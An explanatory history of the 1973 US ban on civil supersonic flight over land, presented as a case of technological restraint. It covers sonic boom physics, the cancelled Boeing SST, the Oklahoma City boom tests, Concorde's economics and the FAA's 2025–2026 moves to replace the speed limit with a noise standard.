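# The 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land as a case of technological restraint

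## What did the United States ban in 1973, and why?

Since April 27, 1973, a federal rule has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, issued the rule to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, the explosive noises they hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. The rule, now 14 CFR 91.817, covers US land and territorial waters and sets the limit at Mach 1, the speed of sound in the air around the aircraft. (Mach 2 is twice that speed.) The ban applies to airlines, manufacturers and private owners, but not to the armed forces.

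Two years before the ban, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to cruise faster than sound. No airline flies a supersonic airliner today, and people who think governments could slow the development of artificial intelligence cite the episode as a case of a country deliberately holding back an advanced technology. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) proposed replacing the ban's speed limit with a noise limit, more than fifty years after the ban.

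### How a boom forms

An aircraft pushes air aside as it moves, and each push spreads outward as a pressure wave at the speed of sound, Mach 1. The waves travel ahead of an aircraft flying below Mach 1, but a faster aircraft outruns them, so waves made at different moments pile up and reach a listener together. The combined waves form a cone that trails behind the aircraft like the wake of a boat. The cone narrows as speed rises. The sine of the angle between its side and the flight path is 1 divided by the Mach number, so the angle is 30 degrees at Mach 2.

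The nose, wings and tail of a supersonic aircraft each make their own shock waves, which merge on the way down. *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), a paper that argues for repealing the ban, explains that sound travels faster through the compressed parts of the pressure pattern, so these gather at the front while the low-pressure parts gather at the back. Usually only two shocks are left at ground level. The pressure jumps, falls steadily to below normal and jumps back, which looks like a letter N on a graph, and a listener hears two bangs a fraction of a second apart. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it crosses Mach 1, and sweeps out a long strip of ground called the "boom carpet".

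Engineers usually state the strength of a sonic boom as its overpressure, which is how far the first jump in pressure rises above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). The National Bureau of Standards collected the measurements of the 1960s for the Environmental Protection Agency's *The Effects of Sonic Boom and Similar Impulsive Noise on Structures* (1971). Concorde, the British-French airliner then in flight testing, made a boom of about 2.3 psf at Mach 1.3 and 45,000 feet. The Bureau took about 2 psf as typical for an SST cruising at Mach 2 and 60,000 feet. That figure applied along the center of the strip of ground the boom reached, which was about 90 nautical miles wide.

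That is only about a thousandth of ordinary air pressure, but it arrives almost instantly. In a uniform atmosphere, overpressure falls with the three-quarters power of distance, so doubling an aircraft's altitude reduces the overpressure on the ground by only about 40 percent. Acceleration through Mach 1 can also focus the shocks on a narrow crescent of ground, where Boeing's designers expected as much as 16 psf from their SST.

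### The airliner program and the test booms

Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde together. On June 4, 1963, the airline Pan Am announced options on six of them, and the next day President Kennedy announced that the US government would subsidize an American supersonic transport (SST). According to Dourado and Hammond, the US government was determined to outdo Concorde, which would carry at most 128 passengers at Mach 2, with a plane that would carry up to 300 at Mach 3. Aluminum cannot withstand the heat of Mach 3 flight, so the designers turned to titanium and lost years looking for a way to fabricate it.

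Kennedy also wanted to impose commercial discipline by requiring manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the cost and capping the government's share at $750 million. No bidder offered more than 10 percent, but Boeing still won the design competition around the start of 1967. The FAA ran the program itself, which was awkward because it would later have to regulate sonic booms.

An SST could fly over land only if people below would tolerate its sonic booms, and the early signs were poor. Between 1956 and 1963, the Air Force faced more than 14,000 damage claims, according to Gizmodo. In 1961 and 1962, military jets made 150 supersonic passes over St. Louis. Nine in ten residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35 percent found them annoying.

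The FAA chose Oklahoma City for a longer test without asking its officials or residents (Slate, 2014). The city seemed likely to accept the test. A major Air Force base was nearby, one in four local jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. From February to July 1964, jets produced up to eight sonic booms a day over the city, 1,253 in all. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week. Time magazine reported some of the stranger complaints, including one from a woman who said her furniture was shrinking.

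*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported on the survey that accompanied the flights. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times each. About 73 percent said they could live with eight booms a day, and 27 percent said they could not. About 40 percent believed the booms had damaged their homes.

Both camps could use these figures. An FAA report on the test stressed that "the overwhelming majority felt they could learn to live with" the booms. Opponents could reply that more than a quarter of an aviation town had refused. The opponents seem to have had the better of it, because the test was milder than the real thing would have been. The median boom over Oklahoma City was 1.2 psf, well short of the 2 psf that the Bureau expected from an SST at cruise, and an airline would not have stopped after six months. (Dourado and Hammond write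 that a furious population cut the test short. Time, however, was already calling it a six-month test while it was under way, and six months is how long it lasted.)

The Bureau's report for the EPA also covers a smaller series over Chicago and sets out what the flights cost in complaints and claims:

| City | Booms | Complaints | Damage claims filed | Claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, 1961–62 | 150 | about 5,000 | 1,624 | 825 |
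| Oklahoma City, 1964 | 1,253 | 15,452 | 4,901 | 289 |
| Chicago, 1965 | 49 | 7,116 | 2,964 | 1,442 |

It is hard to say how much of the damage was real. In buildings that engineers had fitted with instruments, booms of up to about 20 pounds per square foot did little more than lengthen some cracks in plaster and paint. But engineers and architects who investigated some of the complaints from ordinary buildings judged about a third of those valid, mostly for broken glass. The Bureau attributed the difference to weather, which makes some booms much stronger than the nominal figure, and to old panes and plaster, which may already be close to failing. Adjusters also paid many small claims without an inspection, and payment criteria differed between cities, which probably explains Oklahoma City's low success rate.

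The financial damage was small. Payments averaged about $220 per million exposures, where one exposure is one person hearing one boom. At that rate, a flight that boomed ten million people would have cost about $2,200 in claims, though the Bureau warned against applying the rate too freely. Annoyance was the larger problem, and there was no agreed way to measure it.

### Congress ends the subsidy

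Opposition became organized in the late 1960s. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens' League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and brought in the Sierra Club and other conservation groups. A coalition against the SST formed in 1970 and grew to 31 organizations.

In its history of the ban, NASA emphasizes the summer of 1968. On May 31 a fighter jet broke the sound barrier 50 feet above the Air Force Academy in Colorado, blowing out 200 chapel windows and injuring a dozen people. The New York Times built an editorial on the incident a week later, although a pass at 50 feet is poor evidence about an airliner at 60,000 feet. On July 21 Congress directed the FAA to set standards for controlling aircraft noise and sonic booms, which gave the agency the power it used in 1973.

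The government decided to restrict sonic booms before it abandoned the supersonic transport (SST). In a January staff newsletter, the FAA (1970) announced that it would prohibit civil SST flights whose booms the public could hear until technology could soften the booms to an acceptable level. The same issue listed $85 million for SST development in that year's budget. Because the aircraft would not be allowed to boom over land, its backers had to plan for supersonic flight over the sea.

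This concession did not save the program, because by then critics had many other objections. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson expressed reservations about the program. Boeing had paid for its 747 jumbo jet itself but resisted contributing even a quarter of the money for the SST, and critics concluded that the SST's commercial prospects were poor. The SST would have carried two thirds as many passengers as a 747 at twice the purchase price.

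The engines were also loud around airports, a separate problem from the boom. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation demanded 12 decibels less noise than before, which meant a heavier engine and wing on an aircraft that was already too heavy. Boeing answered that it no longer planned to put the SST into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes. New research then suggested that exhaust from a fleet of SSTs flying in the stratosphere might damage the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light.

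In March 1971 both houses of Congress narrowly voted against further funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner. The House voted on March 18, and the Senate followed on March 24, by 51 to 46. NASA dates the cancellation to May, when an attempt to revive the program failed. The program had spent more than $800 million and produced a wooden mockup. The votes did not make any flight illegal, and Boeing could still have built the aircraft with its own money, but it didn't do so.

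### Why the FAA limited speed and not noise

A regulator, the FAA, imposed the overland ban under its own statute and for a narrower reason. It proposed the ban on April 10, 1970, eleven months before the votes in Congress, and issued the final rule on March 23, 1973. It published the rule with a long explanation in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of regulations.

The legal basis for the ban was section 611 of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which Congress had added in 1968 to deal with noise and sonic booms. Dourado and Hammond start their account of the rule with the Noise Control Act of 1972, but the FAA had proposed the rule two years earlier. They are right that the complete prohibition was the agency's choice, since Congress had told the FAA to control sonic booms, not to forbid them all.

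The rule concerned only the sonic boom. In explaining it, the FAA said little about the arguments that had done so much damage to the SST in Congress. It left the effects of exhaust on the upper atmosphere to emission standards under the Clean Air Act, and it was handling airport noise in a separate proceeding. It did not weigh whether an SST was worth the money.

Some commenters had asked the FAA to regulate the boom rather than speed. The agency replied that nobody knew what an acceptable boom was. The industry's comments contained no evidence for any particular overpressure limit, or that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. Such a limit would also have been unenforceable. Booms vary with atmospheric conditions, so a flight that nobody noticed one day might startle people the next, and pilots had no instrument that showed them the boom reaching the ground. But crews could tell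 immediately whether they were breaking a speed rule by checking the machmeter, the cockpit dial that shows the Mach number.

A Mach 1 limit is somewhat stricter than necessary, since the boom from an aircraft flying just above that speed at high altitude may not reach the ground. The FAA knew this was possible and allowed applicants to prove it.

The FAA rejected several other proposals to loosen the rule. One commenter wanted to allow any boom that did no damage, but the FAA answered that its goal was to prevent the disturbance itself. Others suggested using regular airline routes as experimental corridors. The FAA refused, saying that the public at large would then bear the risk of the experiment.

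The FAA also rejected requests from several commenters to end all civil supersonic flight, including tests. It wrote that abandoning a new technology was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth", and that research might yet produce a supersonic aircraft that did less total environmental harm than subsonic ones. This passage is evidence against reading the ban as a deliberate decision to give up supersonic travel. The agency meant to stop the booms and hoped that supersonic aircraft would return without them.

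Another commenter asked why military aircraft were exempt. The FAA answered that its authority under that part of the Act covered only civil aircraft. It made no finding that military booms were harmless or that the public had accepted them. By the Bureau's account, military pilots had logged several hundred thousand hours of supersonic training over the continental United States in the preceding decade.

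The FAA conceded that there was no emergency in 1973, when no civil supersonic transport was in service anywhere. It said it acted early so that manufacturers would not design aircraft assuming that regular sonic booms over land would one day be legal. It also hoped to steer them toward alternatives such as the supercritical wing, which is shaped for efficient cruise close to the speed of sound.

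### The burden of proof and the way out

The FAA said the rule rested on the principle that whoever proposes a new and potentially harmful activity must show that it is environmentally acceptable, rather than leaving the people it might affect to show that it is harmful. The summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) suggests that this principle also stood out to lawyers at the time.

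The rule allowed exceptions through what the FAA now calls a special flight authorization. An operator could apply to fly above Mach 1 in a designated test area to show that an aircraft was airworthy, to measure its boom or find ways of reducing it, or to establish the conditions under which no measurable boom would reach the ground. The applicant had to explain why the test could not take place over the ocean and supply whatever the FAA needed for an environmental review. The agency regarded supersonic flight as a privilege and could suspend an authorization at any time to protect the environment. The holder then had thirty days to ask for reconsideration.

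Outside a test area, the operator had to meet a much stricter standard by showing, conservatively and for all foreseeable operating conditions, that no measurable overpressure would reach the surface. An aircraft whose boom only instruments could detect would have failed. The FAA chose "measurable" over "audible" because people differ in what they hear and because nobody could yet predict booms well enough to guarantee that a faint one would stay faint.

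One commenter pointed out that the rule would discourage investment, because no sensible lender would finance a small supersonic aircraft on these terms. A company would have to pay for design, models, a prototype and testing before it could begin to find out whether its customers would be allowed to use the aircraft. The FAA did not dispute the risk, but replied that industry must weigh it against the potential market and that the public should not bear it in the form of uncertain and uncontrolled booms. That reply follows from the principle, but it also meant that companies would have to spend a great deal of money on the chance that the agency would later change its mind. The FAA agreed that it should review the rule and lift any restriction that proved unnecessary, but it set neither a date for the review nor an acceptable noise level.

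### The coast, 1978

The 1973 rule did not prevent sonic booms from aircraft offshore from reaching land. With a boom carpet 90 nautical miles wide, an aircraft flying parallel to the shore 40 miles out could expose the beaches to its sonic boom without entering the United States. Commenters had pointed this out, and the FAA had answered that foreign aircraft over the high seas were a matter for international cooperation through the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for civil aviation.

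The question became practical in May 1976, when British Airways and Air France began flying Concorde to Dulles airport near Washington. Two years later the Secretary of Transportation announced permanent rules under which supersonic transports could no longer create booms when approaching or leaving the country (Adams, 1978, *Statement of U.S. Secretary of Transportation Brock Adams Concerning SST Noise Regulations*).

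According to the FAA, the provision covers civil supersonic airplanes flying to or from US airports, even while they are outside US territory. The United States could not set speed limits on the high seas, and it seems to have got around that earlier difficulty by setting conditions for landing. The 16 Concordes then flying or under construction could keep flying to the United States, subject to a curfew from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and a ban on modifications that made them louder. Any later SST would have to meet the noise limits for subsonic aircraft. Adams added that after 16 months of testing, the department had found no evidence that Concorde, flown under these restrictions, threatened public health or safety.

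## How much of the absence of supersonic airliners did the ban cause?

Only two supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, have carried paying passengers, and no airline has flown either since Concorde retired in 2003. Dourado and Hammond blame the overland ban for this absence. The historian Keith Mc Loughlin, in *Return of the Mach* (2025), blames economics, arguing that the oil crisis of 1973 ruined Concorde's prospects and that passengers chose slower, cheaper jets such as the Boeing 747. These explanations overlap, because closing routes to an aircraft also makes it less profitable. The ban's effect also differs between Boeing's SST, Concorde and later aircraft that were never built.

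### The argument that the ban did it

Dourado and Hammond point out that the ban removed a supersonic aircraft's only advantage on domestic routes, and that the United States has nearly seven domestic passenger flights for every international one. They concede that a large supersonic jet might make sense only on busy coast-to-coast routes, and put more weight on business jets. The business-jet maker Gulfstream told the FAA in 2011 that only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft are over water. In a survey of business-jet operators, most guessed that their chance of buying a supersonic model was zero under the ban and 50 percent without it. Forecasts of demand ranged from 180 aircraft over ten years to 600 over twenty, though several came from companies that hoped to build one.

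The next step in the argument is learning by doing, in which aircraft get cheaper and better as companies build more of them. Dourado and Hammond think a private supersonic industry would have begun with small jets for rich customers and worked up to airliners. Concorde instead started with about 100 seats, and it flew for 27 years on a 1960s design. An average transatlantic round trip on it cost more than $15,000 in 2016 money. Dourado and Hammond expect carbon fiber and better engines to make a modern aircraft much cheaper to fly on, but do not estimate a fare.

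The path from business jet to airliner is a conjecture, and American airliners have more often borrowed their technology from military aircraft. Dourado (2023) also calculates that airliners would now fly at Mach 4 if transatlantic speeds had kept growing as they did from 1939 to the mid-1970s. That trend ends with Concorde, which two governments paid for. Excluding Concorde, airliner speeds had almost stopped rising by 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service, fifteen years before the ban.

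A better argument is that the ban discouraged the development of quieter aircraft. Because the FAA limited speed and not noise, a company that built a supersonic aircraft with a very quiet boom still could not have sold it for routine flights over land. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *Drop the Ban on Supersonic Aircraft* that a ban removes the money and experience that would have produced a quieter aircraft.

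### The argument that money did it

Supersonic flight burns about 5 to 7 times as much fuel as subsonic flight. Concorde had to carry so much fuel that only about 6 percent of its weight could go to passengers and cargo, compared with 20 percent on a 747. With 2 percent less range, it could not have crossed the Atlantic. Part of the problem is that the narrow wings and turbojet engines that suit Mach 2 work badly at the low speeds of takeoff and landing, so every design is a compromise.

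Speed offsets some of this. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, examined the trade-off in its 1980 paper *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*. An aircraft that flies more than twice as fast can carry about twice as many passengers in a day. By 1970 a supersonic airliner would have cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an equivalent subsonic one, but because it did twice the work, its total operating costs would have been only 35 to 45 percent higher. A faster aircraft spreads its purchase price and its crew's wages over more trips, but it burns fuel on every trip, so speed does not reduce the fuel cost per trip.

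OTA also described how lower fares and higher production reinforce each other. One model of the New York–Paris route predicted that about 35 percent of travelers would choose a supersonic flight at a 75 percent premium, and about 80 percent at a 25 percent premium. Carrying more passengers requires more aircraft, and a longer production run makes each aircraft cheaper. In OTA's illustration, better technology that cut fares by 10 percent would enlarge the market from 100 aircraft to 175, and the savings from building more would bring the total fare cut to 17 percent.

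The ban also worsened the economics of supersonic airliners, so the economic explanation cannot simply replace it. Closing the land routes raised the cost of every aircraft that might have flown over the sea. OTA thought that a supersonic design acceptable over land might eventually replace most long-range subsonic jets, but doubted that the next generation of aircraft could do so.

Estimates of the market lost to the sonic boom vary widely. OTA reported in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* that Boeing had expected to lose about a third of the trips it originally forecast. A much later NASA-funded study by SpaceWorks found that US overland routes would add 191 million potential passengers a year for a Mach 2 aircraft, about six times the study's reference market. The gain almost vanished at Mach 5 because an aircraft that fast needs much longer routes.

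None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. According to FlightGlobal, a forecast presented at an airline industry conference in 1967 predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, but airlines eventually put 14 Concordes into service.

### What the dates show

Congress ended Boeing's program two years before the FAA issued its rule, so the rule cannot have killed it. Hammond, writing for the Niskanen Center, agrees and treats the failure as a lesson about governments designing products without customers. Sonic booms still contributed to the failure, since Boeing had already given up on supersonic flight over land. But the program had many other weaknesses, and the historian Mel Horwitch judged that almost any one of them might have ended it. Two studies the FAA sponsored in the early 1960s found no direct economic justification for a supersonic airliner.

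It is harder to explain why Concorde lost customers. Airlines had taken 74 options (reservations, not firm orders) on the aircraft, and US airlines held 38 of them. The dates below come from Heritage Concorde's *Concorde orders and options*, except for Continental's exact day, which comes from a newspaper report.

| US airline | Options | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| United | 6 | November 1972 |
| Pan Am | 8 | January 31, 1973 |
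| TWA | 6 | February 1973 |
| American | 6 | February 1973 |
| Eastern | 6 | February 1973 |
| Braniff | 3 | February 1973 |
| Continental | 3 | March 29, 1973 |

Some of the February dates may be too early. The Press' *No Concorde purchase* (1973) called Continental the fourth US airline to cancel in two months, but by this list it was the sixth. Even so, United, Pan Am, TWA and Continental had given up 23 options before the ban took effect on April 27.

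The oil shock came later still, in October. Most of the Concorde options dated from 1963 to 1967, and the biggest American customers had withdrawn months before the crisis. Dourado and Hammond instead write that airlines placed more than 70 orders after test flights in 1972 and 1973, then canceled many of them when the oil crisis hit. Mc Loughlin also emphasizes oil, which cannot explain the earlier withdrawals, though expensive fuel certainly hurt Concorde once it was flying.

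Pan Am had enough reasons to turn down Concorde without either the ban or the oil shock. According to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, the airline had lost $150 million since 1968. It calculated that Concorde would use two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, and it already expected fuel prices to soar. The makers were asking $46 million for each Concorde with spares, compared with $25 million for a 747, which had about three times as many seats. Pan Am thought it might have to charge 20 percent more than first-class fares for a flight to Paris that was three hours shorter.

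The ban could have influenced airlines before it took effect, because the FAA had proposed it in April 1970, giving them three years to plan for it. The French news agency AFP reported in *Les États-Unis interdisent le survol de leur territoire par des avions civils* (1973) that the prospect of a ban had not influenced Pan Am or TWA, which meant to use Concorde over the Atlantic. That is convincing for those two, but the other five airlines held 24 of the 38 options and flew mostly within the United States, where a Concorde limited to subsonic speed would have been nearly pointless. Continental denied that the ban was a factor, but it also said it could not make effective use of Concorde's "extraordinary capabilities" on its existing routes. For a largely domestic airline, the expected speed limit seems an obvious part of the reason.

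The British government, however, told Parliament in 1976 that the reasons for canceling Concorde were "specific to each airline", according to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates. In February 1973, weeks before the FAA acted, a minister said that sales could recover no more than part of the development cost. Earlier governments had said the same, according to Hansard (1973).

### What Concorde could and could not do

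Air France and British Airways began Concorde service in January 1976, from Paris to Rio de Janeiro and from London to Bahrain. The American ban affected neither route. Flights to Washington followed in May, but service to New York did not begin until late 1977 because the Port Authority, which runs the city's airports, had barred Concorde from Kennedy airport in March 1976 over noise on the ground. Airways' *US Supreme Court Lifts Ban Concorde* describes how the Supreme Court cleared the way for the flights in October 1977.

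London to New York became Concorde's only profitable route. British Airways had expected to fly its Concordes for 7.5 hours a day but flew them for only 2.6. Air France closed its services to Washington and Mexico City in 1982, when the flights were half empty and losing nearly $5 million a year. Britain and France had shut the production line in September 1979, after a program that cost more than $4 billion by British figures. British Airways later reported profits by concentrating on New York and raising fares, but only by leaving out the cost of developing and buying the aircraft.

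Most of these routes crossed oceans, where Concorde could fly at full speed, and they still lost money. This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming the ban for Concorde's failure. Dourado and Hammond accept that the ban "merely contributed" to it.

The Texas airline Braniff ran the only scheduled Concorde service across the American interior. From January 12, 1979 to May 31, 1980, its crews took over British and French Concordes at Washington and flew them on to Dallas. Heritage Concorde's *Braniff Airways Concorde Operations* recounts that the FAA required American registration for this leg, so ground staff changed the letters on the tail with tape. The pilots had trained to fly at Mach 2 but had to stay at Mach 0.95. Concorde was only about 20 minutes faster than an ordinary jet on the 1,172-mile route, according to *History Special Braniff the Only Concorde Service in the USA*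 (2022).

At cruising altitude Mach 1 is about 660 miles per hour, so the distance takes roughly 112 minutes at Mach 0.95 and 53 minutes at Mach 2. The ban therefore added at most an hour to those passengers' trip, and less after allowing for climbing, accelerating and slowing down. Airliners could still cross the Atlantic at supersonic speed.

Braniff's Concorde service never made money. TravelUpdate's *Did you know that Braniff operated Concorde in the USA?* reports that as few as 20 percent of seats sold and that the price of jet fuel rose by 121 percent. Kaeser, in *Braniff Concorde Foray*, adds that interest rates had reached 20 percent by the time Braniff ended the service. The service's failure is weak evidence about demand for supersonic flight over land, because its flights over land were subsonic.

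Washington to Dallas was also too short for Concorde to get the full benefit of its speed. OTA estimated that a supersonic airliner is twice as productive as a subsonic one only on flights longer than about 2,000 nautical miles. At 1,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance to Dallas, the advantage falls to a little over 60 percent. The serious loss from the ban was New York to Los Angeles and a few similar routes.

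### An airliner without a ban

The Soviet Union had no equivalent ban and, at almost 7,000 miles across, had strong reason to want faster flight over land. Its Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, before Concorde. It made 55 scheduled passenger flights from November 1, 1977 until June 1, 1978, when the authorities withdrew it nine days after a crash on a test flight.

The Tu-144 was a poor aircraft. It needed its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout supersonic flight, and early versions could fly only about 1,600 miles. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes instead of talking. Its failure shows that permission to make sonic booms was not enough for a supersonic airliner to succeed, but it is weak evidence about how a better aircraft would have done over the United States.

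### Restrictions in other countries

Other countries were also unwilling to accept sonic booms. In April 1970, the month of the FAA's proposal, a British minister told Parliament that no member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, had offered a corridor for supersonic flight, and that six were considering bans, at least over populated areas (Hansard's *Supersonic Flights (OECD Countries)*). In January 1972 the British government still knew of no country that had enacted a ban (Hansard, 1972), so the American rule seems to have been among the earliest.

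Governments chose different rules. Canada prohibited supersonic flight over areas above a certain population density, according to SlashGear's *Why Were Supersonic Concorde Flights Never Conducted Over Land?* Australia allows it if the boom does not reach the ground, in practice up to about Mach 1.15, and parts of Siberia are open to supersonic flight. Middle East Airlines, which still hoped to buy Concordes in 1973, planned to slow them down over France.

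No treaty bound these countries to act together, but their governments separately reached similar conclusions about sonic booms. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* describes national prohibitions and treats the lack of agreed international standards as an obstacle to new aircraft. Allowing booms over the United States in 1973 would have opened the largest domestic market, but probably not Europe.

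### The aircraft nobody built

NASA and the major manufacturers tried again in the 1990s with the High Speed Civil Transport, a 300-seat airliner meant to cruise at Mach 2.4. They accepted that it would have to slow down over populated land, but industry forecasts still put sales at 925 to 1,270 aircraft by 2025. The program ended in 1999 because the design could not match the costs of subsonic jets or meet the airport noise limits likely to apply by the time it entered service. The sponsors believed that ocean routes were enough to support the airliner, and problems other than the ban stopped them.

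A more recent NASA study, described in Assembly's *NASA Engineers Explore Pros and Cons of Supersonic Air Transport*, found potential passenger markets on about 50 transoceanic routes. The ban has never applied to supersonic cruise over the open ocean, so it cannot directly explain why no airline flies those routes at supersonic speed today.

The ban probably mattered most for business jets. Their owners want to fly between many cities at short notice, so a jet that can fly supersonically only over water is poor value. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2001 that supersonic flight over land was "essential" for such jets, and estimated a market of at least 200 aircraft over ten years.

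Several companies planned supersonic jets despite the ban. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) lists Aerion's plan for a 12-passenger jet that would fly at Mach 1.4, with a subsonic cruise speed of Mach 0.95, and Spike Aerospace's plan for an 18-passenger jet that would fly at Mach 1.6. Aerion closed in May 2021 after failing to raise the money to put its jet into production. The ban could explain this failure, because it shrank the market that investors could count on, but so could the expense and risk of developing a new supersonic aircraft, which exist under any rule.

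### Without the ban

Without the ban, Boeing's SST would very probably still have failed and Concorde would still have lost money. Replacing the ban with a noise limit would not have helped much in the 1970s either. More than a quarter of Oklahoma City's residents had rejected booms weaker than an SST's, so any limit the public would accept would have kept the same aircraft below Mach 1 over land. With no federal rule at all, states and cities might well have tried to restrict supersonic flights themselves, as the Port Authority did over airport noise.

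A noise limit instead of a speed limit would have made a difference later, once engineers could shape an aircraft to soften its boom. It would have given companies a target and a reason to spend money reaching it, which the speed limit did not. So the ban probably explains little of the absence of supersonic airliners in its first two decades, and more of the absence of small supersonic jets since then. Nobody knows whether those jets would have led to affordable airliners. Dourado wrote in 2023 that no existing aircraft could meet even the fairly permissive noise limit he proposed, a fact that both critics of the ban and skeptics of supersonic travel can cite in support of their views.

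The ban most directly hurt manufacturers, their investors and travelers rich enough to pay Concorde's fares, and it benefited the many people under the flight paths. A Concorde flying at Mach 2 from New York to Los Angeles would have saved time for about 100 passengers, and its sonic boom would have been heard across a strip 90 nautical miles wide. That strip would have covered about 250,000 square miles, or a twelfth of the contiguous United States.

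Dourado thinks the country gave up a key technology to spare a "vocal minority", and notes that only about 3 percent of people in Oklahoma City complained. But filing a complaint takes effort, and many more told interviewers that they could not live with the booms. He also found a boom in NASA's simulator surprisingly mild, but he had traveled there to hear it, while residents under a busy route would have heard several a day without choosing to. If cheaper aircraft would eventually have followed, ordinary travelers also lost something, though there is no way to count them.

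## Why is the ban being lifted, and has supersonic travel come back?

The FAA is replacing the ban because President Trump ordered it to in June 2025 and because test flights have shown that an aircraft can fly slightly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. Its proposal would drop the speed limit but still keep almost all booms from reaching the ground. The agency seems not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 1973 ban remains in force. No airline flies faster than sound, and the company leading the attempt to build a supersonic airliner plans to sell turbines to data centers first.

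### Flying just above Mach 1

Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, at about 340 meters per second near the ground and about 295 in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft flying at 320 meters per second at that height is supersonic and makes shock waves, but it is moving more slowly than sound does at ground level. As the shock waves descend, their lower edges enter warmer air and pull ahead of the upper edges. This bends the waves back toward the sky, an effect engineers call Mach cutoff.

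In still air, an aircraft can fly at up to about Mach 1.15 without its boom reaching the ground. The shock waves move across the country at the aircraft's own speed, and they cannot descend to a level where sound travels faster than that. Sound travels at about 340 meters per second near the ground, so the boom misses the ground if the aircraft flies slower than this. At cruising altitude, where sound travels at about 295 meters per second, that limit is 340/295, or about Mach 1.15.

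Weather and terrain change the limit. When the air at ground level is at freezing point, sound travels there at about 331 meters per second, and the limit drops to Mach 1.12 if the air above stays the same. A tailwind at cruising altitude also lowers the limit, because the aircraft covers the ground faster at the same Mach number. High terrain lowers it too, because the air at the surface is usually colder there. The FAA expects operators to work out a safe speed for each route from weather data and a model of how booms travel.

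Los Angeles to New York is about 3,980 kilometers. Counting only the cruise, in still air, the trip would take:

| Speed | Kilometers per hour | Hours | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 (ordinary jet) | 903 | 4.4 | – |
| Mach 1.15 (Mach cutoff) | 1,221 | 3.3 | 69 |
| Mach 1.7 | 1,805 | 2.2 | 132 |

Mach cutoff flight saves passengers about half as much time as flying at Mach 1.7. It may also be an expensive way to save an hour, because drag rises steeply around Mach 1.

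Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that wants to build an airliner called Overture, tried the technique with a small test jet, the XB-1. The jet first passed Mach 1 over California's Mojave Desert on January 28, 2025, and did so again on February 10, in a flight the FAA cites as a demonstration of Mach cutoff. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026), the XB-1 was the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier.

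The effect was already known. The FAA had allowed for it in 1973, and NASA had measured it in an earlier project called FaINT, in which the sound that reached the ground was a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. But nobody has yet relied on it for daily service across a continent in changing weather, which is much harder than making a few test flights over a desert.

### Softening the boom

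Low-boom design would allow higher speeds. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, has a long, sharp nose and a body shaped to keep its shock waves from merging. This is meant to make the pressure on the ground rise more gradually, so that people hear a thump instead of a boom.

NASA's target for that thump is 75 perceived-level decibels (PLdB), a unit based on how loud a sound seems to a listener. A gradual rise in pressure therefore scores lower than an abrupt one of the same size. Concorde's boom measured about 105 PLdB, which would sound roughly ten times as loud.

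The X-59 first passed Mach 1 on June 5, 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). It reached about Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet, but the booms of an F-15 monitoring it from nearby drowned out any sound the X-59 made (Hatfield, *NASA’s X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). A week later, the X-59 reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). NASA wants to test the plane's sound on the public at that speed and altitude.

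These flights showed that the X-59 can fly at its intended speed and height, but they did not show that it is quiet. NASA plans to fly it over several American communities, study how people perceive the thump, and give the results to regulators. The study would resemble the 1964 Oklahoma City survey, but with a much softer sound. It could also supply the evidence the FAA lacked in 1973 about how much boom people will accept.

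### From Congress to the executive order

In 1973 the FAA agreed that it should review the ban, but for decades its work on supersonic rules was mostly about airport noise. In 1990 it proposed holding supersonic aircraft to the same takeoff and landing noise limits as other jets, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, Congress told the FAA to take the lead in developing American and international standards for civil supersonic aircraft. The FAA proposed takeoff and landing limits in 2020, then turned to negotiating an international standard instead. In January 2021 it simplified the application for special flight authorizations. Few companies have needed one. The FAA counts four in all, for the private spacecraft SpaceShipOne in 2003, a Gulfstream business jet in 2010, the XB-1 in 2024 and an uncrewed aircraft from the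 company Hermeus in 2026.

In May 2025 Senator Ted Budd and Representative Troy Nehls introduced matching bills called the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act. They would give the FAA a year to allow civil flight above Mach 1 as long as no boom reached the ground. President Trump signed Executive Order 14304 on June 6, 2025, before Congress had acted. The order directed the FAA to repeal the ban, set an interim noise standard, and complete its noise certification standards by June 6, 2027.

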